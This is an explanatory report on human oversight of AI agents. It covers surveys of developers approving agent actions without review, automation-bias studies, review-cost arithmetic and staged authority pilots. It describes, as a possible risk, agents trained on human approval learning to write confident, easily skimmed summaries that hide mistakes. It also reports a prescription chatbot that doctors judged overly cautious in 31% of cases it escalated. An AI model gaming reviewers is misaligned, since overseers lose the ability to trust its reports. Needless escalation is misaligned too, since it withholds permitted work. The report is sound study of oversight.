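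Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards. Overall, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code the agent wrote. A developer's colleagues will see that code, but it would not show that the agent had read a password file. Only 20% of developers reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

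The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents also approved more without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none). Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the association remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

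This seems to conflict with surveys in which people want more oversight as the stakes rise. One possible explanation is that developers of medical or industrial software rely on later checks, such as testing before release, and so worry less about each action. The study can't show whether this is true, because the developers reported their own habits and were not a representative sample. The researchers also discarded nearly two thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too fast.

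### How habits change with experience

Users give agents more authority as they gain experience, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%.

Yet experienced users also stopped the agent more often. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work an agent does between a user's message and its next stop), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In the terms used for the loan agent, users move from being in the loop to being on the loop as they gain experience.

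Interruptions are weaker evidence of supervision than they seem. Users made only 32% of them to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also have given the agent harder tasks, which would need more input from anyone. They still interrupted only 9% of turns.

The "experienced" users were not typical either. The data covered only people who had signed up since September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more permissive from the start, and people who disliked handing over control may have stopped using the product long before reaching 750 sessions. Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time to show how much individuals change.

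Salerno and colleagues asked people whether they had changed, and about a third said they had become less careful about permission requests. The researchers think that is probably an underestimate. The reasons included familiarity with the agent and the number of requests. Familiarity may reflect the agent's good record, but fatigue from frequent requests is not evidence that the agent deserves less checking.

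Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to make up only 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions. An AI model made these classifications, and when Anthropic checked them by hand, it found that the model sometimes labelled actions as having human involvement when they had none. The true share is therefore probably below 73%.

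Humans were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving every step takes more time. The agent stopped to ask questions more often on complex tasks, which restores some human control, but only when the agent recognises that it is unsure.

Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, while finance, sales and other business uses each accounted for a few percent at most. Anthropic acknowledges that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where checking an agent's work can take as much expertise as doing it. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but our loan officer has no equivalent test for a refused loan.

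### Is the authority growing or shrinking?

Daily use of agents rose from 14% to 37% between Stack Overflow's 2025 and 2026 surveys. The 2026 survey was a smaller follow-up, so the exact increase is uncertain, but a change that large is unlikely to come only from differences between the samples.

Coding agents are also increasingly allowed to act without step-by-step approval. In mid-2026, the share of Claude Code users with rules that skip permission requests was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. On August 14, Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on most of its plans, replacing requests for the user's approval with an automated check that reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. Anthropic initially left the choice to administrators on its Enterprise plan, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

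Defaults matter because many people never change them. A developer who used to approve each command may now supervise the agent less closely without having decided to trust it more. Some employers have made that decision for their staff, as Garner Health did when it set the automated mode as the default for all 550 employees.

Surveys by VentureBeat, a technology news site that polls its readers and panel members about AI, give the clearest sign of a move in the other direction. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said their organisation let agents make certain changes to live systems without human review, or was building towards this within a year. The share fell to 56% in August, as Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. That 56% includes 32% who already allowed it for specific low-risk agents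 or changes and 24% who planned to.

The two samples were made up of different people, and the share who make the final decision on AI purchases rose from 44% in July to 53% in August. The table shows these decision-makers' answers separately, with an estimate for everyone else.

| Respondents at organisations with autonomous agents | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Allow or plan unreviewed changes, all respondents | 75% | 56% |
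| The same, final purchasing decision-makers | 88% | 61% |
| The same, everyone else (estimated) | about 65% | about 50% |
| Expect to keep human review for the foreseeable future | 20% | 42% |

The estimate assumes that decision-makers were as common at organisations with agents as in the whole sample. If so, both groups became more cautious. Decision-makers were the more permissive group, so their larger share in August should have raised the overall figure slightly and can't explain the fall.

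Chance is also unlikely to explain the 19-point fall, if the number of respondents at organisations with agents was about the same in July as in August. The August group had about 118 of the survey's 140 respondents, which would give a margin of error of about nine points for a random sample.

But neither sample was random, and other answers changed implausibly fast. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between July and August. A month earlier, the share who fully trusted automated evaluations had nearly tripled, according to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*. Companies rarely change their tools or opinions that quickly, so each survey probably attracted somewhat different companies, in ways that job titles do not show.

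In an earlier wave, which Machine Learning Times republished, about 66% allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them. The share would then have risen to 75% before falling to 56%, though the first figure may be a share of a different group. The fall may still be partly real, since 61% of August's respondents who test their agents before release said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed a customer within the past year. But VentureBeat would need to survey the same organisations again to show that they had changed their policies.

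Some companies have taken authority back after granting it. Sinch, which sells software for communicating with customers, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that 74% had rolled back or shut down an agent that dealt with customers, most often because it exposed customer data. The share was 81% among organisations with the most mature governance. Stricter rules may have failed to prevent problems, but these organisations may also have deployed more agents or been better at noticing when one went wrong. The survey doesn't show how many of the agents went back into use, or whether they then had less authority.

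## Does human review make the decisions better?

Professionals who would delegate only if a person checks the result are assuming that the check works. Review improves decisions only if reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce. Researchers have studied this among recruiters, bankers, judges, police officers and military cadets, and in most of these studies people were poor at telling good AI advice from bad.

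### Bankers and recruiters with a biased AI

The test closest to our loan officer's situation is an experiment from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants for jobs and loans.

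The applicants were 528 members of the public who had completed two tasks that February. The researchers measured how well they would do a job by having them add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. To test how reliably they would repay a loan, the researchers lent them experimental money worth €4.30, tripled it, and let them return any amount they liked.

The team then trained AI models to predict these results. A "fair" version used only age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version, which also used gender and nationality, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

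About a third of the professionals worked without AI, a third with the fair version and a third with the generic one. Each made 12 choices between two applicants. The researchers warned those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those using the fair AI that relying on it would prevent this. The screen also showed the AI's grade for each of an applicant's characteristics. Bankers earned money according to how much one of their chosen applicants had repaid, and recruiters according to how many sums one of theirs had solved.

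The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

The generic AI still changed whom the professionals chose. Those working without AI favoured women, those using the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those using the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

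Gaudeul and colleagues correctly conclude that human oversight does not prevent discrimination by an AI system, but their experiment had no group in which the AI decided alone. Because the professionals ignored so much of the generic AI's advice, their choices were probably less biased than its own would have been, though still biased. They ignored the fair AI's advice just as much.

Most participants would also have earned significantly more by following either AI every time, so a banker who overrode the biased one for the sake of fairness could expect to lose money. This is realistic, since banks reward repaid loans too, but it means the experiment tested the professionals' priorities as well as their ability to spot bad advice. The researchers had told them about the bias, and a hidden one would presumably have been harder to correct.

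Thirteen participants later gave interviews. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well, and they asked for more guidance on what to look for when deciding whether to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, endorses that request and recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. To be useful, the guidance would have to be specific. For example, a bank could tell its officers to override the agent when an applicant has documents the agent did not read. Telling them to use their judgement would add nothing, since the professionals in the experiment were already free to do that.

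### Does training help?

Military cadets were less likely than civilians of the same age to follow bad advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Army's West Point academy with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. Three features, such as the shape of the tail, distinguished the two. After answering, participants usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

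The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| Result in the easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not follow correct advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

These are shares of all such rounds. In rounds where the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the public followed it 18% of the time and cadets 8%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

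The figures for correct advice probably overstate algorithm aversion, because a participant counted as following the advice only if they changed their answer. The paper describes the analysis as covering advice that contradicted the first answer, but it includes about as many rounds as one would expect if it covered *all* the easier rounds with AI advice. If it did cover them all, many of the participants who "rejected" correct advice had already given the correct answer.

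The cadets' training, which includes responsible use of AI, may explain this. They also responded more to evidence about quality, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the source had "undergone extensive testing" as when testing was still under way, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

But the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%. The public did barely better than chance, so they had good reason to follow advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, and neither those scores nor people's background in AI predicted who followed wrong advice. The cause may be something else about the cadets. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference.

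Older evidence on training is less encouraging. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify a system's output. So a bank can't assume that training its loan officer to be aware of automation bias, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act envisages, will make her resist it.

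### Why reviewers miss mistakes

A reviewer can correct an AI system only by having information the system lacks or by noticing an error it made. The professionals in the Commission's experiment had little chance to do either, because the researchers deliberately built the models from the same facts the professionals saw on the screen. A banker could give income more weight than the AI did, but had no other information that might reveal a mistake. By contrast, a loan officer who can phone the applicant may learn something that gives her a reason to disagree with the AI.

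Some reviewers also have too little time to act, however skilled they are. In 2018, a self-driving car in the United States hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine recounts that the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for its operator to stop paying attention, and that it alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before the collision.

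Time is not always the main constraint on human review. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to judge targets suggested by Israel's Lavender system were probably wrong. They think operators' use of the system reflected how much uncertainty their commanders were willing to accept. If so, giving operators more time for each target would not have solved the problem.

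Reliable systems are hard to supervise because their errors are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If our loan officer's agent gets 98 of every 100 files right, she reads 49 sound decisions for every bad one, and it would be natural for her to expect the next one to be sound too.

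Seeing the AI's answer first makes people more likely to agree with it, according to research cited by Mitchell and colleagues. An algorithm can also influence people who think they are deciding for themselves. Green describes experiments with simulated court cases in which judges, law students and laypeople gave a defendant's risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk score. A judge who departs from the score may therefore still give risk more weight because of it.

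With agents, the person approving the actions is often the same person who wants the job finished, which gives them a reason not to check too closely. Nobody can follow every step of a long task, and Mitchell and colleagues report that even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passed its tests.

### Conditions that might improve review

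If seeing the AI's answer first sways people, one remedy is to have them record their own decision before they see it. Participants in Kahn and colleagues' experiment did this, yet some still switched from a right answer to a wrong one, so it is at best a partial remedy. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it didn't measure how much this step helped.

Planting known errors among the agent's decisions can help an organisation manage its reviewers as well as test its compliance. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed errors as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. Planted errors might also keep reviewers more alert by making mistakes less rare, though that is a guess. Mitchell and colleagues also propose having people regularly do the work without AI, assigning review to someone who does not benefit from approving the output,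 and letting the agent finish a coherent piece of work before a person reviews it as a whole.

These ideas are sensible, but Mitchell and colleagues took most of them from earlier research on other kinds of automation and did not test them on people overseeing agents. The remedies also have drawbacks. An employer that measures how carefully its staff review decisions is monitoring them, and could use the data in performance evaluations. Initial evidence suggests that users may also dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too heavily on AI.

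Better explanations are less likely to help than they seem. Green cites studies in which explanations did not help people use predictions better and sometimes led them to trust wrong ones. In the Commission's experiment, the professionals could see how the AI had graded every characteristic, but they followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one.

### Two arguments against relying on oversight

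Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, more than half of them laws or bills. He argues that people can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make flawed algorithms seem safe enough to use.

The evidence for the first flaw shows people both wrongly accepting algorithms' outputs and wrongly overruling them. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often overruled algorithms, frequently to detain people whom the algorithm had recommended releasing. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, which a rule giving judges the final say allows.

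The second flaw follows from the first. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed courts to consider COMPAS in sentencing as long as judges kept their discretion. COMPAS predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about the tool's errors and biases and relied on judges to correct them. Green shares the court's worry but thinks relying on judges was the wrong remedy. If officials trust an algorithm only if people override it often, they should improve it or stop using it. Relying on overrides also shifts responsibility from the agency leaders who chose the algorithm to front-line staff, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

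Green does not want to leave the decisions to algorithms. He wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a decision, and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. An agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

Mitchell and colleagues make a different argument, that supervising AI erodes the skills people need to supervise it. They build on a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does, the less its operators practise, so they are less prepared to take over when it fails. A loan officer who has spent three years just approving an agent's decisions may struggle to assess an unusual business that the agent misjudges.

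The paper also describes a feedback loop. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that an agent is doing well, and may train the agent on that approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and reviewers will then find even fewer mistakes. This risk is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that it has happened.

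They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than authorising an agent's actions as it works through a long plan, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Much of their evidence of declining skill comes from users' own accounts and from studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing. People may also lose some skills while gaining others, such as a sense of when an agent is going wrong. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt its coding agent more often than new users would fit this, although it has other explanations.

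Others object that better tools for following an agent's work would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that no interface can help a reviewer who is exhausted or lacks the expertise to judge the work. The most sweeping objection is that well-aligned agents will not need supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet demonstrated such agents, and that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail some of them however well its developers train it.

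### Where reviewers have caught errors

Green's own paper contains one of the best counterexamples. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to help staff decide which families to investigate for child abuse or neglect. An evaluation found that the staff overrode many of its errors. They may have succeeded because, unlike the professionals in the Commission's experiment, they had other information about the family to compare with the algorithm's score.

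The Parliament Magazine's article gives other examples of successful human oversight. Operators of self-driving cars have successfully taken over in dangerous situations, and millions of people have spotted factual errors in ChatGPT's answers. These successes don't show what share of errors people catch, because nobody counts the ones that chatbot users miss.

Rejecting a machine's output can also be a fatal mistake. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own judgement.

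The counterexamples weaken Green's first claim more than the second. They show that people can oversee algorithms in some settings, but a law that requires human review everywhere assumes that it always works, which the evidence doesn't support either. Some of the judges' overrides are also hard to evaluate, because whether a judge was wrong to detain someone the algorithm would have released depends partly on how one weighs a person's liberty against the risk of a crime. But disagreement about that tradeoff couldn't justify treating Black defendants differently from white defendants with the same score.

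The Parliament Magazine's article proposes requiring developers of each high-risk system to run randomised trials to find out whether people can use its good advice and reject its bad advice. This fits well with Green's demand for evidence. In an experiment by the article's author and colleagues, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

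### When a person makes the result worse

Even a careful reviewer can make decisions worse if the AI is better at the task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be "quite a bit better".

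Combinations of people and AI did best when people alone outperformed the AI, and in tasks such as creating content. When the AI was better, letting a person make the final decision tended to reduce accuracy. For example, *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) describes a test of spotting fake reviews in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

Even when a person working with AI does worse than the AI alone, the combination can still beat an unaided person. Vaccaro and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to the abstract in The Living Library, so few of the experiments could have involved anything like today's agents.

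Since then, AI has overtaken professionals at more of the tasks they might review. In April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston reported that an AI model had diagnosed patients better than doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). In October, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which it announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system and a group of physicians worked through simulated cases by asking for information, ordering tests and revising their diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results.

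| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from a medical journal | 83% | 36% with reference works, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians were generalists, as Lapid (2026) reports in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, and each worked alone. A hospital would probably bring in specialists for the hardest cases. Simulated cases also can't show whether patients would be better off. A table of such studies published with *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, shows that this limitation is common in this research.

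Microsoft compared the AI with physicians but did not test physicians reviewing the AI's diagnoses. A doctor who would rarely think of the right diagnosis herself may still recognise it when the AI proposes it, or notice that a proposed diagnosis doesn't fit the test results. Microsoft's planned hospital study will not show whether this kind of review helps either, because it will compare the AI's assessments with ones that physicians make independently.

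It is possible to work out how good the reviewer would have to be. Of 100 very hard cases, the AI gets 83 right and 17 wrong. Suppose the physician replaces a share *c* of the wrong diagnoses with the right one, and a share *w* of the right diagnoses with a wrong one. The number right after her review is then

83 + 17*c* − 83*w*

Review helps only if 17*c* is greater than 83*w*, so she must be about five times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to spoil a right one. If she corrects 5 of the 17 and spoils 4 of the 83, the total rises by one, to 84. If she spoils 8 instead, it falls to 80. For a loan agent that gets 98 of every 100 files right, the reviewer would have to be 49 times as likely to correct a wrong decision as to spoil a right one. As agents improve, a reviewer whose own skill stays the same becomes more likely to make the decisions worse.

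This counts all mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are. In the earlier example, wrongly approving a large loan cost the bank €50,000. If wrongly refusing a good customer costs it €2,000 in lost profit, the bank still gains when the officer blocks 24 good loans for every bad one she stops. Her review would then increase the bank's profit even though it made the decisions less accurate. This calculation leaves out the harm to the 24 customers.

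## What follows for how agents should be deployed?

A bank can turn most of the conditions professionals name into settings in the agent's software or rules for its staff. There is plenty of published advice on how to do this but much less evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about people reviewing suggestions also hold when agents act on their own.

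### From conditions to design choices

There is good evidence that requiring approval for consequential actions makes people willing to delegate, but much weaker evidence that it catches mistakes. The bank could require the loan officer's signature for mortgages but let the agent request missing payslips on its own. The consultancy Deloitte sensibly advises companies to make easily reversible decisions quickly and scrutinise the rest, though this is advice rather than a research finding.

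Limited permissions work even when nobody notices a mistake, provided the software enforces them. An agent with no access to the payment system can't pay out a bad loan, even if a tired loan officer misses the problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a setup in which an agent can propose changes to a website but can't publish a page or write to the live database. There is also some evidence that limits encourage people to delegate, since nearly all the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey were more willing to grant read-only access.

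Workers ask for logs. Salesforce, which sells AI agents, had YouGov survey 2,132 full-time knowledge workers in Australia and New Zealand in September 2025. Salesforce's *Three Quarters of ANZ Knowledge Workers Embrace AI Agents* reports that 47% said more transparency and control, such as knowing what an agent did and why, would increase their confidence, and 45% said the same of access to expert technical support. Respondents were predicting their own reactions, and the first answer combines seeing what the agent did with controlling it, so the survey can't show how much a log alone would help. A record of what the agent did is also more reliable than the agent's explanation of why, because the explanation is also an output that could be wrong.

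Escalation rules determine which cases an agent must pass to a person, and they can matter more than small differences in accuracy. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 medical records. Each system answered a question about a patient, such as whether their kidneys were injured within two days of a CT scan, and stated how confident it was. An oversight policy then sent some answers to a clinician. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate alone (72.8% and 72.5%). To qualify for a target of 76%, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second only 29.6%, probably because the second system's confidence better indicated which of its answers were wrong. The researchers had to assume how good the reviewers would be, and 76% is far lower than a bank would accept. Still, the comparison shows why a bank should test the escalation rule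 together with the agent.

Language models often misstate their confidence, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government. The bank should therefore also escalate cases for reasons that do not depend on the agent's confidence, such as a large loan or conflicting payslips.

An appeals process has public support and some legal backing, but there is little evidence on how many mistakes it corrects. The bank could find out by counting how many refused applicants appeal and how often they win. If hardly anyone appeals, the refusals may be sound, or applicants may not know they can challenge them.

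The last condition is that a named person is responsible. In the Salesforce survey, 59% of non-managers were concerned about a lack of accountability, compared with 29% of managers. 60% of non-managers and 34% of managers were concerned about the reliability of AI's output. Fear of blame may explain the gap on accountability, but it explains the gap on reliability less well.

Salesforce calls accountability the top concern, at 38% of all respondents, but it reports higher figures for privacy (46%) and reliability (40%). The overall figures for accountability and reliability are also much closer to managers' answers than to non-managers'. If the overall figures and the breakdown by role come from the same questions, only about a quarter of respondents were non-managers, and the overall figures understate how worried ordinary staff are.

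Naming someone as responsible for an agent does not settle who is liable for its mistakes. Utah has been testing an AI system that renews prescriptions, and the health law professor Michelle Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it was unclear whether the company behind it would bear the responsibility that a prescribing doctor normally bears. For the loan agent, the bank should name the manager who sets the agent's limits and can switch it off. Naming the officer who signs the files risks putting her in the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

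### When is approval worth having?

In purely financial terms, having a person approve each decision pays when

chance of error × loss × chance the reviewer catches it > cost of review + cost of good decisions wrongly overturned

This example uses a new set of invented figures for the loan officer. The agent wrongly approves 2% of loans, and each of these mistakes costs the bank €5,000. The officer catches half of them, which saves an average of €50 per loan (0.02 × €5,000 × 0.5). Each review costs €15 in her time. She also refuses 3% of the good loans, and each refusal loses €600 in profit, or about €18 per loan reviewed (0.98 × 0.03 × €600). Her review therefore gains the bank about €17 per loan.

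The table shows how easily the result changes.

| Situation | Losses prevented | Cost of review | Good loans refused | Net result per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% errors, half caught | €50 | €15 | €18 | gains about €17 |
| 2% errors, a fifth caught | €20 | €15 | €18 | loses about €13 |
| 1% errors, half caught | €25 | €15 | €18 | loses about €8 |

The last row differs from the first only in that the agent makes fewer errors. At the original 2% error rate, she has to catch about a third of the errors for her review to break even.

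Few banks know what share of errors their officers catch. Planting known errors would help, but a bank would need to plant many. If an officer caught 8 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 64%, so the bank still couldn't tell whether her review was worth having. The bank would do better to pool the results of many officers over several months.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads financial documents. Review is worthwhile if

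*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*

where *q* is the chance that the software is right, *r* is the chance of an error remaining after review, *c* is the cost of review and *L* is the loss from an error. The paper uses the rule to show that no single confidence threshold suits every field in a document, because some errors cost more than others.

This rule gives the opposite answer for our loan officer. She misses errors in 1% of the decisions and wrongly refuses good loans in nearly 3%, so *r* is about 4%, twice the agent's error rate. Under the rule, the bank would accept the agent's decisions without review. The answers differ because this rule counts every error equally, while in our example approving a bad loan costs the bank €5,000 and refusing a good one costs only €600.

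The €600 measures only the bank's loss. If the bank counted another €600 for the harm to each applicant the officer wrongly refuses, the gain from her review would disappear. Whether review is worthwhile can therefore depend on whether the bank counts applicants' losses as well as its own.

When agents take many steps, errors can also spread from one action to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models this and finds that reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even when reviewing an action costs more than the expected harm from that action alone. In the paper's example, the expected harm from an action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. The model is conceptual and assumes that review removes all the harm, so the one-fifth figure is only an illustration.

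A reviewer who knows the numbers can follow such a rule fairly easily. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked AI-written drafts. Its instructions stated that looking something up took 3 minutes and a missed error wasted 10 hours, so checking every line saved time only if more than 4.5% of the lines were wrong. Across 540 sessions, the model nearly always checked either everything or nothing, switching between the two near the error rate at which checking began to save time. A bank would find it much harder to learn its own error rate than to follow the rule.

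### What the rule leaves out

The rule doesn't cover everything a bank owes its applicants. Someone refused a mortgage may have a legal right to human intervention. They may also feel disrespected if no person considered their case, even if the decision was correct. And someone has to be able to explain the decision and answer for it. It is more honest for the bank to treat these as limits than to try to put a price on each. For example, it could have a person decide every contested refusal afresh, whether or not that pays.

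An average can also hide who bears the errors. Suppose most of the agent's mistaken refusals fall on self-employed applicants. If each refusal costs the bank little, the rule would give it no reason to review them, even though the bank would be treating that group unfairly.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If a software update makes the agent misread one kind of payslip, it could approve hundreds of bad loans in a day, and a bank that could absorb a steady 2% error rate might not survive so many errors at once. A daily limit on the agent's lending would protect against this better than asking the officer to be more careful.

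### Widening authority step by step

A bank can decide in stages how much authority to give its agent, as Utah is doing in a prescription pilot that started in January 2026. A chatbot made by Doctronic asks patients about their medicines, symptoms and medical history, then decides whether to renew an existing prescription. It can't prescribe anything new, change a treatment or renew controlled substances, and it passes complex cases to a doctor. Patients can ask for a human doctor at any point. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the phases.

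| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | A monthly sample of 5% to 10% |

In the first phase, doctors review prescriptions before the pharmacy receives them. In the second, they find mistakes only afterward, so they can correct a patient's treatment but may be too late to prevent the first dose.

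The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor then reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information, and the share approved by at least one doctor rose to 97%. The second review could only raise that share, because it left out the cases the first doctor had approved. Doctors judged that the system was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to a doctor.

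These results are encouraging, but Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, and they judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered. They could have noticed a dangerous combination of drugs the patient reported, but not a symptom the chatbot failed to ask about. An independent review has begun. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents and did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

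The agreement has two weaknesses that a bank should avoid. It names the measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but not the results needed to pass. If the parties decide those after seeing the data, they can easily justify moving to the next phase. The first phase is also small. Even if none of the 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of such harm could be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. After 1,250 patients without serious harm, that upper limit would fall to about 0.24%, which may still be too high for a system that renews prescriptions for a whole state.

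Two proposals add useful details, though neither comes with evidence that it works better in practice. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) would widen an agent's authority separately for each skill. Promotion would require evidence of competence at that skill and a person's recorded authorisation, while a drop in quality would demote the agent automatically. It makes sense for demotion to be easier, because a wrong demotion usually only adds some extra review. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) would let authority expand and contract with current evidence, but never beyond a ceiling that people have set. The bank could set its ceiling at €20,000, for example, so that even an excellent record on small loans would not let the agent approve a mortgage alone.

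### From in the loop to on the loop

Before the bank stops requiring the officer's approval for a kind of loan, it should know how often the agent is wrong on that kind. In the earlier example, approval is no longer worth requiring when the error rate falls below about 1.3%. If the bank checked 1,000 loans and found 5 errors, the true rate would probably be below 1.2%. If it checked only 200 loans and found 1 error, the observed rate would be the same, but the true rate could be as high as 2.8%, so the bank should keep checking. It would also have to wait long enough for bad borrowers to miss payments.

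The record must include mistaken refusals, which don't show up as missed payments. To find them, the bank could grant a small random sample of the low-value loans its agent would refuse and see how many borrowers repay. The bank would lose some money, but without such a test it might give authority to an agent that looks accurate only because it refuses too many people. The bank could also have officers decide a sample of files before seeing the agent's decisions. That would be cheaper and faster, but it would show only whether the agent agrees with the officers, who may share its mistakes.

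The bank also needs evidence that the officer can still step in. If the agent queues its approved loans until five o'clock, the bank could plant some bad ones in the queue and see whether she stops them in time. If she doesn't, the agent is in effect working alone. That might be acceptable for small loans if the error rate is low enough. For mortgages, the bank should keep the approval step and improve the review, for instance by giving her more time per file.

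A high approval rate and the officer's growing comfort with the agent are both poor evidence for removing the approval requirement. Anthropic cautions that automatic approval may have risen among its experienced users partly because they changed the default settings to suit their preferences.

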